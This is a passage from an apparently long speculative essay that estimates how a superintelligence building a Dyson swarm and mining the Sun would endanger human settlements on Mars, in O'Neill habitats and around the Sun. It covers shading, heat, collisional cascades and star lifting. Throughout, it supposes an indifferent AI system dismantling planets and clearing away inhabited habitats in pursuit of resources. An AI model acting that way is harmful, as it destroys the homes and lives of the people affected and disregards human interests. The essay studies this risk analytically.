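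Smith concludes that Mars is the best place to build a swarm. A spacecraft needs to change its speed by 12.6 kilometres a second to enter orbit around Mercury but by only 2.8 at Mars, and Martian temperatures are easier on equipment and workers. These are sensible reasons for a project staffed and supplied from Earth, and Smith had in mind a fairly small one that would match the power humans use now. These advantages would matter much less to machines that could make their own replacements on Mercury. Smith also gives Mars's distance from the Sun as 1.88 times Earth's, apparently confusing it with the length of the Martian year. The correct figure is 1.52, so Martian sunlight is about one and a half times as strong as he calculated, which strengthens his case for Mars.

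The amount of material needed to capture the Sun's light depends on the design of the collectors. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the mass of the classic swarm, based on Dyson's proposal, at about that of Jupiter, and notes that a swarm closer to the Sun would need less. A foil weighing about 0.8 grams per square metre would be so light that sunlight's pressure could hold it up against the Sun's gravity. A full sphere of such foil at Mercury's distance would weigh roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, about a thirtieth of the mass of Ceres. A superintelligence that could make working collectors this thin would not have to dismantle any planet to capture the Sun's light.

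This is the best reason to think that the ground under a town on Mars might be left in place, at least for a while. But Bostrom's point about computers and defences applies here too, and a system building those would still have a use for the planets once the asteroids ran out.

The danger to settlers would depend on where they lived. Asteroid material takes the least energy to remove of any in the solar system, and a small asteroid might last only days once mining began. But there are so many asteroids that a particular one might go unmined for years. The Moon is close to Earth, where a superintelligence would probably start, and its material takes little energy to launch, so people there could be among the first to lose their homes. A research station on Mercury would be in a similar position. Mars would come later, although removing its material takes only about a fifth as much energy per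 kilogram as removing Earth's.

Earth would probably be the last of these bodies to be dismantled, but that would not make it the safest. A new superintelligence would first use the factories and power stations already on Earth, and this industry could make the surface too hot for people long before any machine started dismantling the core. People who moved to Mars would escape that early industry, but Mars would take much less energy to dismantle.

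## A Mars city when a Dyson swarm surrounds the Sun

A Dyson swarm could destroy a city on Mars without any machine landing on the planet. Collectors between the Sun and Mars would shade the city, while those beyond Mars's orbit would not block its sunlight but would heat the planet from every side.

### How the light would fade

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, so it would shade Mars. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, considers how their 31-year schedule would dim sunlight on Earth, and sunlight on Mars would dim by the same proportion. The light would hardly change for about 27 years, fall by a few per cent by year 28, and mostly disappear in the last two or three years.

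Those dates are based on the rate at which material leaves Mercury. The material then takes five years to process, so nearly all the darkening would come after the last of the planet had been launched.

The sunlight would fall suddenly because the swarm grows exponentially. A swarm that blocks 1 per cent of the light needs fewer than seven more doublings to block all of it, however long each doubling takes. The table gives the time left at three of the growth rates discussed for automated industry.

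| Sunlight blocked | Time left if the swarm doubles every year | Every 6.5 months (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 5.4 years | 30 weeks |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 3.6 years | 20 weeks |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 1 year | 6.5 months | 3 weeks |

Farmers on Mars would not notice a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, because the planet's oval orbit already gives it about 45 per cent more sunlight at its closest point to the Sun than at its farthest. Astronomers would notice the swarm much sooner, because its warm collectors would give off infrared light. By the time the collectors blocked a ten-thousandth of the sunlight, the Sun would look 2 or 3 per cent brighter at an infrared wavelength of 10 micrometres.

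Mars might not be completely dark. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors have the same total area as a sphere at Mercury's distance, so they would block all the sunlight only if none ever passed in front of another. If their positions were random, about 37 per cent of the light would get through, and Mars would still receive more than four times as much as Jupiter does now. A builder that wanted the rest would add more layers. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, expects a complete swarm to have an optical depth of several, meaning that a straight line outward from the star would meet several collectors on average. If the average were three, about 5 per cent of the light would escape.

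### Whether Mars would freeze

Accounts differ on how cold a shaded Earth would get. Drescher describes its surface freezing within months and cooling towards the temperature of deep space, with the oceans following over centuries. In an online discussion of the Mercury plan, a commenter replied that the collectors would have to give off heat, and guessed that Earth would average about −60 °C if they re-radiated two-thirds of the Sun's energy as infrared.

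The reply is right about the physics, because a swarm can't hold on to the energy it collects. If one of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors were iron and kept all the energy it received as heat, it would warm by about 5 K every second and melt within about four minutes. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* reports that Dyson made the same point when he said that the structure, seen from outside, must shine with the star's full power, shifted into the infrared.

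Using the energy for something first makes little difference. A computer turns all its electricity into heat, and Wright notes that nearly everything else people do with energy ends the same way. If the swarm radiates evenly in all directions, the heat reaching each square metre at Mars's distance *d* is

*F* = *L* / (4π*d*²)

where *L* is the Sun's output. This comes to about 580 watts per square metre, the same as today. The size of the swarm doesn't appear in the formula, so it makes no difference to Mars whether the collectors orbit near Mercury or near Earth.

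Mars might get slightly warmer. Its surface reflects about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches it but would absorb most of the swarm's infrared, which could raise the average temperature from 210 K to about 220 K. This estimate balances the radiation Mars absorbs against the radiation it emits, which works fairly well because Mars has a negligible greenhouse effect, according to Skeptical Science. Earth is harder to predict because its air would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground, weakening the greenhouse effect.

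If a fraction *g* of the energy never returns as heat, the waste-heat formula applies with 1 − *g* in place of 1 + *q*. Losing a third of the energy would cool Mars from 210 K to 190 K, and Earth from 288 K to about 260 K (−13 °C) if the greenhouse effect kept its strength. Even with no greenhouse effect, Earth would average about −43 °C, so the commenter's −60 °C is too low.

A third is also far too much to subtract. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, lifting material off Mercury stores only about one-thirtieth of the captured energy, and nearly all the rest becomes heat somewhere near Mercury, so Mars would cool by about 2 K. Launching probes to every galaxy within reach would have even less effect, because it would use the swarm's power for only six hours.

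### When the cold account would be right

Mars would freeze if the Sun's energy went elsewhere for a long time. A swarm might beam most of it out of the solar system, turn it into antimatter, or use it to lift matter out of the Sun. Wright also mentions proposals for a "stellar engine" that would push a star through space by sending out its radiation unevenly. Planets on the dim side would get less heat.

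A more ordinary cause would be a swarm shaped like a belt. Material launched from Mercury starts out in the plane of Mercury's orbit, and moving it to a steeply tilted orbit takes a large change in velocity, about 48 kilometres a second for a tilt of 60 degrees. A builder might therefore fill a belt near that plane first, although very light collectors could gradually tilt their orbits using the pressure of sunlight.

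Mars's orbit is tilted by about 5 degrees relative to Mercury's. A dense belt extending slightly more than 5 degrees to each side of Mercury's orbital plane would shade Mars all year while catching only 9 per cent of the Sun's light. The other 91 per cent would pass above and below the belt and miss Mars. The belt would radiate its own heat widely, so Mars would get roughly a tenth of the heat it gets now and would average about 120 K. A swarm that began with this belt could darken Mars almost two years ahead of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule.

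At 120 K the Martian air would freeze. It is nearly all carbon dioxide, which already freezes at the winter pole, as *Mars Part II* describes. About 170 kilograms of gas lie over each square metre of Mars, and freezing that gas releases about 100 million joules. The ground could radiate this heat away in about six weeks if no heat arrived from outside, or in just under three months behind the belt. The atmosphere would then cover the ground as a layer of dry ice about 11 centimetres thick.

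Even if Mars received no heat from outside, heat leaking from its interior would keep the surface at about 25 K, compared with 3 K in deep space. The settlers already need sealed buildings and heating, so the cold would strain their equipment without necessarily killing them.

### Why plants and solar panels fail in the warm dark

In the more likely case, where the swarm radiates evenly, Mars stays as warm as it was but goes dark. Wright gives the temperature of a complete swarm of radius *R* as

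*T* = *T*\* × √(*R*\*/*R*)

where *T*\* and *R*\* are the star's surface temperature and radius. At Mercury's distance this is 633 K, or 360 °C, which is too cool to glow visibly. From Mars, the swarm would be a black disc 29 degrees across, with stars around it. Someone facing it through a window that let infrared through would feel as much warmth as from the Sun.

Plants can't live on that warmth, because photosynthesis needs light with wavelengths shorter than about 0.7 micrometres and the swarm's radiation peaks at about 4.6. Only about 5 parts in 100 billion of its energy would be at wavelengths plants can use. Crops would therefore get roughly ten billion times less usable light than before, which a larger greenhouse could not make up for.

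Solar panels fail for a similar reason. A particle of light can free an electron in a solar cell only if its energy exceeds a threshold called the band gap. *The interesting case of a single-junction solar cell in outer space* (2021) analyses an ideal cell that neither absorbs nor emits radiation below its band gap. A silicon cell of this kind could absorb only about two millionths of the swarm's energy.

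A laboratory experiment shows the same kind of loss on a small scale. In *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) connected two vials of silver particles in parallel to one electrical supply. The voltage could pull the particles into a chain that conducted current. Usually only one vial developed a chain, because the chain lowered the voltage across both vials and left too little to form another, even though the second vial was still connected. The general law the physicists draw from this is disputed, but the shading of Mars doesn't depend on it.

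Mars would lose less than the second vial did, because the swarm's surface, at 633 K, would still be much hotter than the Martian ground. Settlers could use mirrors to focus the infrared on a boiler and run a turbine. With the boiler at 500 K and the cold side at 280 K, a standard formula for practical heat engines that Wright uses gives an efficiency of 25 per cent. The boiler would also radiate away about two-fifths of the heat it received, so about 15 per cent of the energy reaching the mirrors would become electricity. Carbon dioxide in the air would absorb some of the infrared before it reached the mirrors, but a city that built enough of these plants before the swarm blocked the sunlight could still power its lamps with the swarm's waste heat.

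### A swarm beyond Mars's orbit

A superintelligence might prefer a larger swarm because cooler computers can do more with the same energy. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) puts a sphere at 300 K about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth, just outside Mars's orbit. By Wright's formula, a swarm there could do about 2.2 times as many calculations as one at Mercury's distance, but it would need 19 times the area. Wright concludes that the best use of limited material is usually a small, hot swarm. A shaded Mars is therefore more likely than an overheated one, at least until the builder has more material than it needs.

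A planet inside a complete swarm still gets its sunlight, and it also gets infrared from every direction. Heat that the collectors radiate inward may cross the interior several times before it escapes, and Wright's earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) includes these crossings in its model. The effect on the planet follows from a short calculation:

1. The outside of the swarm must radiate the Sun's whole output, which fixes its temperature, *Tₛ*. This is 394 K at 1 AU and 302 K at 1.7 AU.
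2. The interior fills with radiation at that temperature, so every square metre of the planet receives σ*Tₛ*⁴ watts, where σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated power.
3. Sunlight alone would keep the planet at *T*₀, so it supplies σ*T*₀⁴ watts per square metre on average.
4. The planet warms until it radiates the sum of the two.

Its new temperature is therefore given by

*T*⁴ = *T*₀⁴ + *Tₛ*⁴

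Mars starts at 210 K, so a complete swarm at 1.7 AU would warm it to about 318 K, or 45 °C. The table compares other positions for a complete swarm that radiates evenly and leaves no gap for Mars.

| Distance of swarm from the Sun | Temperature of swarm | Sunlight on Mars | Average temperature of Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 AU (Mercury's distance) | 633 K | None | About 220 K (−53 °C) |
| 1.1 AU (just beyond Earth) | 375 K | None | About 220 K (−53 °C) |
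| 1.7 AU (just beyond Mars) | 302 K | Unchanged | 318 K (45 °C) |
| 2.13 AU | 270 K | Unchanged | 292 K (19 °C) |
| 5 AU (near Jupiter) | 176 K | Unchanged | 232 K (−41 °C) |

A complete swarm at 2.13 AU would warm Mars to the temperature of a mild spring day, although the air would still be far too thin to breathe. The same swarm would make Earth dangerously hot.

### Peters's photovoltaic sphere

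The most detailed study of what happens to a planet inside such a structure, *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025), is about Earth. It examines whether a sphere of solar cells could power a civilisation without ruining its home planet. Peters, a solar energy researcher, told pv magazine that the project was absurd but fun to think about.

His model is an energy balance. The solar cells form a grey layer, which absorbs only part of the radiation that strikes it, and a black layer on the outside helps them lose heat. A larger sphere is more efficient because its cells are cooler. At 1 AU the sphere would be at around 400 K, and the best material could turn at most 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity.

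According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K. The formula above gives 138 K. A black planet at Earth's distance averages 278 K in sunlight alone, and a complete swarm just beyond its orbit would raise that to 416 K.

pv magazine reported the opposite conclusion, that a sphere extending beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life. Peters's own summary is more careful. Only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could let life survive, but even that would warm the planet enough to require some way of controlling its temperature. To keep the warming under 3 K without one, a complete swarm would have to be beyond Saturn, by the simple balance. The material would be hard to find. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024)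 estimates that Earth's entire mass would make a thin shell with a radius of at most 4.5 AU, so the builder would need the giant planets.

Peters proposed a partial swarm instead. It would cover 22 per cent of a sphere 2.13 AU from the Sun, use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon and deliver 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, or 4 per cent of the Sun's output. Earth would warm by less than 3 K.

That last figure depends on the design of the panels. If they were black on both sides, the simple balance gives a warming of 7 to 10 K. Peters's panels could cause less warming if they sent most of their heat outward, and the electricity they generate also takes away some of the energy. But that electricity would turn back into heat if machines in the swarm used it. The model covers radiation rather than climate, so it is a weak guide to what clouds, ice and water vapour would do on a planet that had warmed by 140 K.

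Mars would warm more than Earth inside the partial swarm, because it starts with less heat. If the panels sent inward just enough heat to warm Earth by 3 K, Mars would warm by about 5 K. Panels black on both sides would warm Mars by about 16 K. Neither increase would threaten a city already enclosed by sealed walls.

The silicon could be a bigger problem. Peters's panels work out at about 0.2 millimetres thick, roughly the thickness of the silicon in an ordinary solar panel today. But Mars contains only about 10²³ kilograms of silicon, so even using all of it would not be enough. Thinner panels would ease the shortage. Peters also stopped at 4 per cent to keep Earth habitable, and an indifferent system would have no reason to stop there.

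### What a nuclear-powered city could survive

In June 2018, a dust storm spread around Mars and blocked so much sunlight that NASA's solar-powered Opportunity rover permanently stopped communicating. The Curiosity rover, which runs on heat from decaying plutonium, kept working through the storm.

A city needs far more power than a rover, mainly to grow food. Crops grown under lamps turn only 1 or 2 per cent of the electricity into food people can eat. An adult eats about 120 watts' worth of food on average, so each person would need roughly 10 kilowatts for lamps. If everything else took another 10 kilowatts per person, a city of 100,000 people would need 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

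Fuel would not be the tightest limit. Fissioning a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules. If the reactors turned a third of that into electricity, the city would use 2.3 tonnes a year, so a stockpile of 100 tonnes would last about 43 years.

Mining more uranium would be worthwhile only with breeder reactors. Measurements from orbit suggest that a tonne of ordinary Martian rock contains about 0.16 grams of uranium, of which only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Using the uranium-235 alone would yield about 30 megajoules of electricity per tonne of rock, probably less than it takes to crush the rock and extract the uranium. Breeder reactors, which turn the rest of the uranium into fuel, would yield more than 4,000 megajoules, so the city could run on about 14 million tonnes of rock a year, the output of a large mine.

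Spare parts would probably run out first. A typical LED lamp lasts about 50,000 hours, or eight and a half years at 16 hours a day. If each farm lamp used 600 watts, the city would have about 1.7 million of them and would have to replace nearly 200,000 a year. To make them, it would need a semiconductor factory, which would need very pure chemicals and precise machine tools. Reactor pumps, air filters and medicines would be similarly hard to make. Earth could send no replacements if the swarm had darkened it too, so the city would last only until it ran out of some essential part it could not make.

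The third limit is getting rid of heat. Reactors that produce 2 gigawatts of electricity also produce about 4 gigawatts of waste heat, and the electricity turns into heat once the city has used it, so the city would have to shed about 6 gigawatts. On a dark Mars at 210 K, radiators at 350 K could do this with a surface of about 8 square kilometres. Inside a swarm at 1.7 AU, they would need about 22 square kilometres, because the sky would be warm in every direction. The city could build the extra radiators and run air conditioning, and it would still have sunlight for its crops. But much of the extra heat would arrive during the swarm's last doubling, from half complete to complete, when the average temperature would climb from about −11 °C to 45 °C.

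A Mars city that already ran on nuclear power could survive either kind of swarm for at least a few years. It might last for decades with well-stocked warehouses, and much longer with breeder reactors and a full range of factories. Moving underground would help little against darkness or heat, because the settlers would still depend on radiators at the surface.

A solar-powered city would be in much more danger. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, it would have about three and a half years to replace its solar power after losing 1 per cent of its sunlight, and large reactors on Earth usually take longer than that to build. If the swarm doubled every three weeks, the city would have 20 weeks.

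Even a city that could survive indefinitely without sunlight would still be sitting on a planet of unused material. About every three and a half hours, a finished swarm would collect enough energy to lift all of that material into space.

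## A free-flying habitat among swarm collectors

A settlement does not need a planet. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed cylindrical space habitats that would spin to simulate gravity. His largest design was about 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres wide, with mirrors that sent sunlight in through long windows. A superintelligence taking every planet apart would not in itself destroy such a habitat. But a habitat orbiting the Sun would share its space with the collectors of a Dyson swarm, which could shade it, burn it with power beams or crash into it.

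### Shadows

A single passing collector would do little harm. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector one kilometre across casts a full shadow only about 107 kilometres long, and from 10,000 kilometres away it blocks about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight. The harm depends on how much of the Sun the whole swarm covers.

If a complete swarm formed near Mercury's orbit, a habitat at Earth's distance would lose its sunlight on the same timetable as Mars, and the swarm's waste heat would keep it warm, as it would Mars. O'Neill's mirrors would reflect that heat towards the windows, but ordinary glass absorbs most of it, so the windows would get hot while the farms stayed dark. Settlers with a reactor could grow food under lamps, but they would have no ground to mine for more fuel.

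Unlike a planet, a habitat can move. Moving closer to the Sun would be fatal inside a complete swarm, because the swarm radiates inward too, and a black object at 0.3 AU would settle at about 690 K. If the swarm were only a belt, tilting the habitat's orbit would work better. A belt that extended 5 degrees to each side of its central plane would permanently shade a habitat orbiting in that plane. Tilting the orbit by 10 degrees would take a change in velocity of about 5 kilometres a second and give the settlers sunlight for two-thirds of the year, with two dark spells of about two months each.

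### Power beams

Each square kilometre of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors beams 3 gigawatts to Mercury. If the beam is as wide as the collector, its intensity is about 3,000 watts per square metre, roughly twice that of sunlight at Earth. A habitat crossing the beam at 30 kilometres a second would be out of it in about a second, unharmed.

Combined beams are more dangerous. Suppose a million of these collectors sent their power through a circle 10 kilometres across. Each part of the hull would spend a third of a second in the beam and absorb enough energy to melt nearly 5 millimetres of aluminium. The danger would be greatest near the receiver. If 10²⁴ watts converged on Mercury's disc, the beams there would be about 40 million times as intense as sunlight at Earth.

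The settlers might get no warning, because a beam in empty space is invisible from the side. An indifferent system would presumably switch off a beam when its own collectors had to cross it, but it would have no such reason to protect people.

### Crowding in Earth orbit

Satellites around Earth already form a small swarm. McDowell's *Space Statistics* listed 16,810 active satellites on 17 September 2026, of which 11,114 belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. The catalogue of tracked objects had 34,641 entries, including dead satellites and debris. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) puts the number of smaller pieces of debris, between 1 and 10 centimetres across, at more than a million.

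Operators prevent most collisions by steering their satellites. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) calculates how soon a collision would become possible if all steering stopped. It counts close passes as possible collisions, such as two satellites coming within 10 metres of each other. The time fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025.

Steering also has limits. *Averting `Gravity'* (2026) models it as a satellite's race to deal with each approaching fragment before its closest approach. As fragments multiply, the satellite has less capacity for each one, until it fails to deal with half of them in time and eventually nearly all of them. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) projects runaway growth in debris and collisions in low orbit, and concludes that only removing debris can stop it. Thiele and colleagues note that such runaway growth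 takes decades to centuries to develop.

Much larger constellations may be coming. On 25 November 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million Starmind satellites, which would serve as data centres. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Marcia Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). At least eight other companies have similar plans. The FCC deferred a decision on part of SpaceX's application (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules*, 2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

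Many of these companies want the same orbits. *Rings in the Sky* (2026) explains that satellites that stay above the line between day and night can be in sunlight almost all the time while keeping one side in shadow for cooling. *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (2026) calculates that one shell of such orbits holds about 41,000 satellites spaced 50 kilometres apart. A million 70-metre satellites in these orbits would need nearly all the room they could safely use between 500 and 2,000 kilometres in altitude.

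Other orbits in SpaceX's plan rely on timing to prevent collisions. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026) models some of the shells as 30 rings of 333 satellites each. Any two circular rings at the same altitude cross at two points, so satellites in one ring have to pass through the gaps in the other.

### How soon unsteered collectors would collide

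Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, applied the same reasoning to swarms around stars. Lacki, an astrophysicist who works on the search for alien technology, wanted to know whether a swarm could outlast its builders. If nobody steers the elements (the separate parts of the swarm) and their orbits are random, the average time before a given element hits another is

*t* = 4π*R*²*r* / (*N* × *v* × *A*)

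Here *R* is the swarm's average distance from the star, *r* is the thickness of the shell it occupies, *N* is the number of elements, *v* is the typical speed at which they meet, and *A* is the target area one element presents to another. The numerator is the volume of the shell, and the denominator is the volume one element sweeps through each second multiplied by the number of elements it could meet.

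If elements meet at about orbital speed, and *A* is about the area of one element, the formula becomes

*t* = (*P* / 2π*F*) × (*r* / *R*)

where *P* is the time an element takes to orbit the star and *F* is the total area of the elements as a share of a sphere around the star. For a full swarm at Earth's distance, *P* is one year and *F* is 1. With a shell as thick as its radius, *t* is one year divided by 2π, or about 58 days.

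An O'Neill cylinder is a bigger target. In a full swarm of one-square-kilometre collectors on random orbits, one would hit the habitat about every six hours. Even if the collectors covered only 1 per cent of the sphere, one would hit about every 25 days. A collector of that size built to Armstrong and Sandberg's design would weigh 3,900 tonnes and, at 30 kilometres a second, strike with the energy of more than 400,000 tonnes of TNT.

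The formula also applies to Earth orbit. A million square satellites, each 70 metres across, would cover less than a hundred-thousandth of the sphere they orbit on. But because they would circle Earth about every 100 minutes in a thin shell, each would collide with another after about three months if the orbits were random and nobody steered. The first collision in the constellation would come within about ten seconds.

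### How a collisional cascade grows

A collisional cascade is a chain reaction in which wreckage from each collision causes more collisions. In Lacki's account it develops as follows:

1. **Orbits cross.** The Sun shines in every direction, so a full swarm needs orbits at many different tilts. Without steering, elements on crossing orbits eventually meet.
2. **Two elements collide at high speed.** Lacki assumes that 100 kilojoules per kilogram shatters an element, which is more than twice the usual figure for satellites today. A few hundred metres a second is enough to reach that, and elements at Earth's distance can meet at 30 kilometres a second.
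3. **Fragments destroy more elements.** At that speed, a fragment with one 4,500th of an element's mass can shatter the whole element. The very first fragments are mostly too small to do this, but they blast craters in other elements and throw out larger chunks, some of which are big enough.
4. **The process runs away.** Every broken element adds fragments, so the rate of destruction keeps rising.

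In Lacki's simulations, a cascade in a full, randomised swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun destroys most of the original elements in about 2.3 days. That is about 25 times faster than the 58-day collision time, which counts only collisions between intact elements. Stronger materials would not prevent the cascade, because Lacki estimates that even the strongest material that chemistry allows would break up at about 11 kilometres a second.

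Debris around the Sun would also be harder to clear than debris around Earth. In low Earth orbit, the thin upper atmosphere drags many fragments down. Around the Sun, sunlight can quickly push out only microscopic grains, so larger fragments stay in the swarm until further collisions grind them up.

### How long an abandoned swarm would last

The result depends heavily on how many elements the swarm has and how their builder arranged them. Lacki's sparse case has 340 thin sheets, each as wide as Earth, which would signal to distant astronomers by passing in front of the star.

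| Abandoned swarm at Earth's distance | Average time before an element collides | Time for a cascade to destroy the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full Dyson swarm, random orbits | 58 days | 2.3 days |
| 340 Earth-sized sheets, random orbits | 1 million years | 41,000 years |

Lacki suggests that a careful builder would use nested circular belts instead of random orbits. The tilt would change gradually from one belt to the next, so neighbours would move almost together and any early collisions would be gentle. Jupiter's gravity would eventually stretch steeply tilted circular orbits into long ovals that cross other belts, and Lacki expects this to destroy a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years.

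A swarm dense enough to catch all the Sun's light might not have room for separate belts. Its elements would have to pass through gaps in one another's orbits, as some Starmind satellites would. An element drifting at one centimetre a second is a kilometre out of place after 28 hours, so the swarm could start to break up within days of losing its guidance.

*Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) restates the collision result more simply and mentions a possible way to avoid the collisions, proposed by McInnes. The pressure of sunlight could hold very light swarm elements above the Sun's poles, so they would not need steeply tilted orbits that cross the others. The thin foil collectors that might spare the planets could perhaps do this. But they would lose their balance if they tilted or their surfaces wore out, so they would need maintenance too.

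The follow-up also describes how sunlight blows the dust out of the solar system once its grains are about a micrometre across. A habitat farther out would be in its path. If the whole of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm became such dust, about 0.6 kilograms would pass through each square metre at Earth's distance, at 30 kilometres a second or more. By the erosion rule in Lacki's model, this would strip at least 260 kilograms from every square metre facing the Sun, equal to about 3 centimetres of steel. Designs for large habitats often include several tonnes of radiation shielding per square metre, so the hull might survive, but the windows and mirrors would not. The first dust would arrive about a month after the cascade, giving the settlers some time to prepare.

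### A swarm that steers

A superintelligence would have strong reason to maintain its swarm, so a cascade is likely only if maintenance fails or a rival attacks the swarm. Lacki describes several maintenance methods. Elements could steer by reflecting sunlight, or catch each other with tethers and swing apart. Robots could collect fragments and build them into new elements.

The builder might also remove planets because their gravity disturbs the swarm, even if it has no use for their material. Lacki estimates that taking Earth apart would use a few days of the Sun's energy output, while ejecting Jupiter would use decades of it. A habitat's gravity is far too weak to disturb the swarm, but the habitat itself could be in the way. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* warns that data centres kilometres across would struggle to dodge debris, and an O'Neill cylinder would be even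 larger.

The system could route its collectors around the habitat, push the habitat to another orbit or take it apart. It would have a reason not to smash the habitat in place, because the wreckage would endanger the collectors. That gives the settlers some protection from collisions, but none from robots that dismantle the habitat without leaving debris and recycle the metal.

Clearing a habitat away would count as deliberate elimination under the counterfactual test, because the robots would not have made the trip if the orbit had been empty. This is true even though the people inside play no part in the decision, since the robots would also have come for an asteroid of the same size on the same orbit. If the robots instead swept the whole orbit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything was there, the habitat's destruction would be incidental.

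Settlers whose habitat blocked a useful orbit could offer to broadcast their exact position, never manoeuvre without notice, or move to an orbit the swarm doesn't use. The system would gain from such a deal only if it used fewer resources than sending the robots.

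## A settlement around a star that is being mined

Settlers who moved their habitat out of the swarm's way would still depend on the Sun, and a superintelligence might eventually mine that too. The Sun is so massive that mining it, known as star lifting, would probably take far longer than any other project in the solar system.

### Why a system might take the Sun apart

A Dyson swarm can collect only the light the Sun emits, and over ten billion years of steady burning the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, argue that a growing technological system could come to need more energy than starlight provides and start using its star's mass directly. Carl Feynman (1997), in *Set the controls for the heart of the Sun*, similarly criticized the Sun as "a very inefficient fusion generator".

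The prediction that the Sun will be gone within 10,000 years rests partly on a different motive. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. A system seeking as much computation as possible would therefore want the Sun's matter to build computers, as well as its light to run them. This would apply even without rivals, because the system could always rebuild its machines into something else but could never recover the hydrogen the Sun had burned.

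In the online discussion of that prediction, several people doubted there was any hurry. Someone argued that delay would put distant galaxies out of reach as the universe expands. Someone else replied that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need only six hours of sunlight, so a system could launch them without removing any of the Sun's mass. Sandberg (1997) had already guessed in a mailing-list message that a civilisation could spread among the stars first and think about taking the Sun apart later. Saving fuel isn't urgent either, since the Sun burns only about 0.001 per cent of its hydrogen in a million years. Competition between rival systems is a better reason to rush.

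### How to lift matter from a star

The term "star lifting" comes from David Criswell's chapter in *Interstellar Migration and the Human Experience* (1985). Robert Bradbury (2000), in *SPACE: Stellar Husbandry*, argued that the idea deserved serious attention because Criswell was a serious scientist, known for his work on lunar dust. Criswell also called it "stellar husbandry", and according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) he described how it could make stars last longer. In a 1997 exchange with Sandberg, Paul Hughes recalled that Criswell wanted to turn the Sun into a white dwarf, a small, dense star that no longer fuses hydrogen, and support more than 10¹⁵ people for trillions of years. Feynman, by contrast, wanted to use up the Sun as quickly as possible.

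The simplest way to mine the Sun is to heat a patch of its surface with mirrors, lasers or particle beams until the gas there moves fast enough to escape. Stations in a ring around the Sun's equator could then send beams of charged particles to one another, creating a magnetic field that gathers the gas into two jets above the poles.

Criswell's own version, called "Huff-n-Puff", needs no heating. The stations switch off their beams and fall towards the Sun. When they switch the beams on again, the magnetic field stops their fall and squeezes gas out at the poles. Another version spins a ring that passes over the poles, flinging gas out from the equator instead. This version would be more dangerous for settlers, because the jets would sweep through roughly the plane of the planets' orbits.

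All these methods need enormous power, and a Dyson swarm is the obvious source. Centauri Dreams' *Moving a Civilization: The Caplan Thruster* (2026) describes a plan for moving the Sun in which a swarm supplies the energy to lift the fuel.

### The speed limit

The energy needed to lift one kilogram from the Sun's surface and out of its gravity is

*GM/R* ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules

where *M* is the Sun's mass and *R* is its radius. This is about 3,000 times the figure for Earth. (Harry gives a value for the Sun that is about ten times too low.) The Sun emits 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so its whole output could lift at most 6.3 × 10²² kilograms a year, a little less than the mass of the Moon. At that rate, removing all 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms would take about 31 million years.

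The calculation makes several simplifications:

- It assumes perfect efficiency. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, use an estimate for laser-driven lifting that is 100 times higher per kilogram, which would stretch the job to about three billion years.
- It charges the same energy for every kilogram. Gas deep in the Sun takes more energy to remove, but the Sun's internal heat already supplies about half of the total, so these two errors roughly cancel.
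- It keeps the Sun's output constant, although a lighter star is much dimmer.

The dimming matters most. For stars somewhat lighter than the Sun, brightness falls roughly with the fourth power of mass, while the energy needed per kilogram changes little. If the Sun's brightness kept pace with its shrinking mass, the time needed to reduce it to a fraction *m* of its present mass would be

*t* = (31 million years / 3) × (1/*m*³ − 1)

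Removing half the Sun would then take about 73 million years, and each further tonne would take longer because less light would be available to lift it.

### Faster lifting with fusion

A system could avoid this limit by fusing some of the hydrogen it lifted. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to lift 3,300 more kilograms. At that rate, fusing about one Saturn mass of hydrogen could power the removal of the entire Sun.

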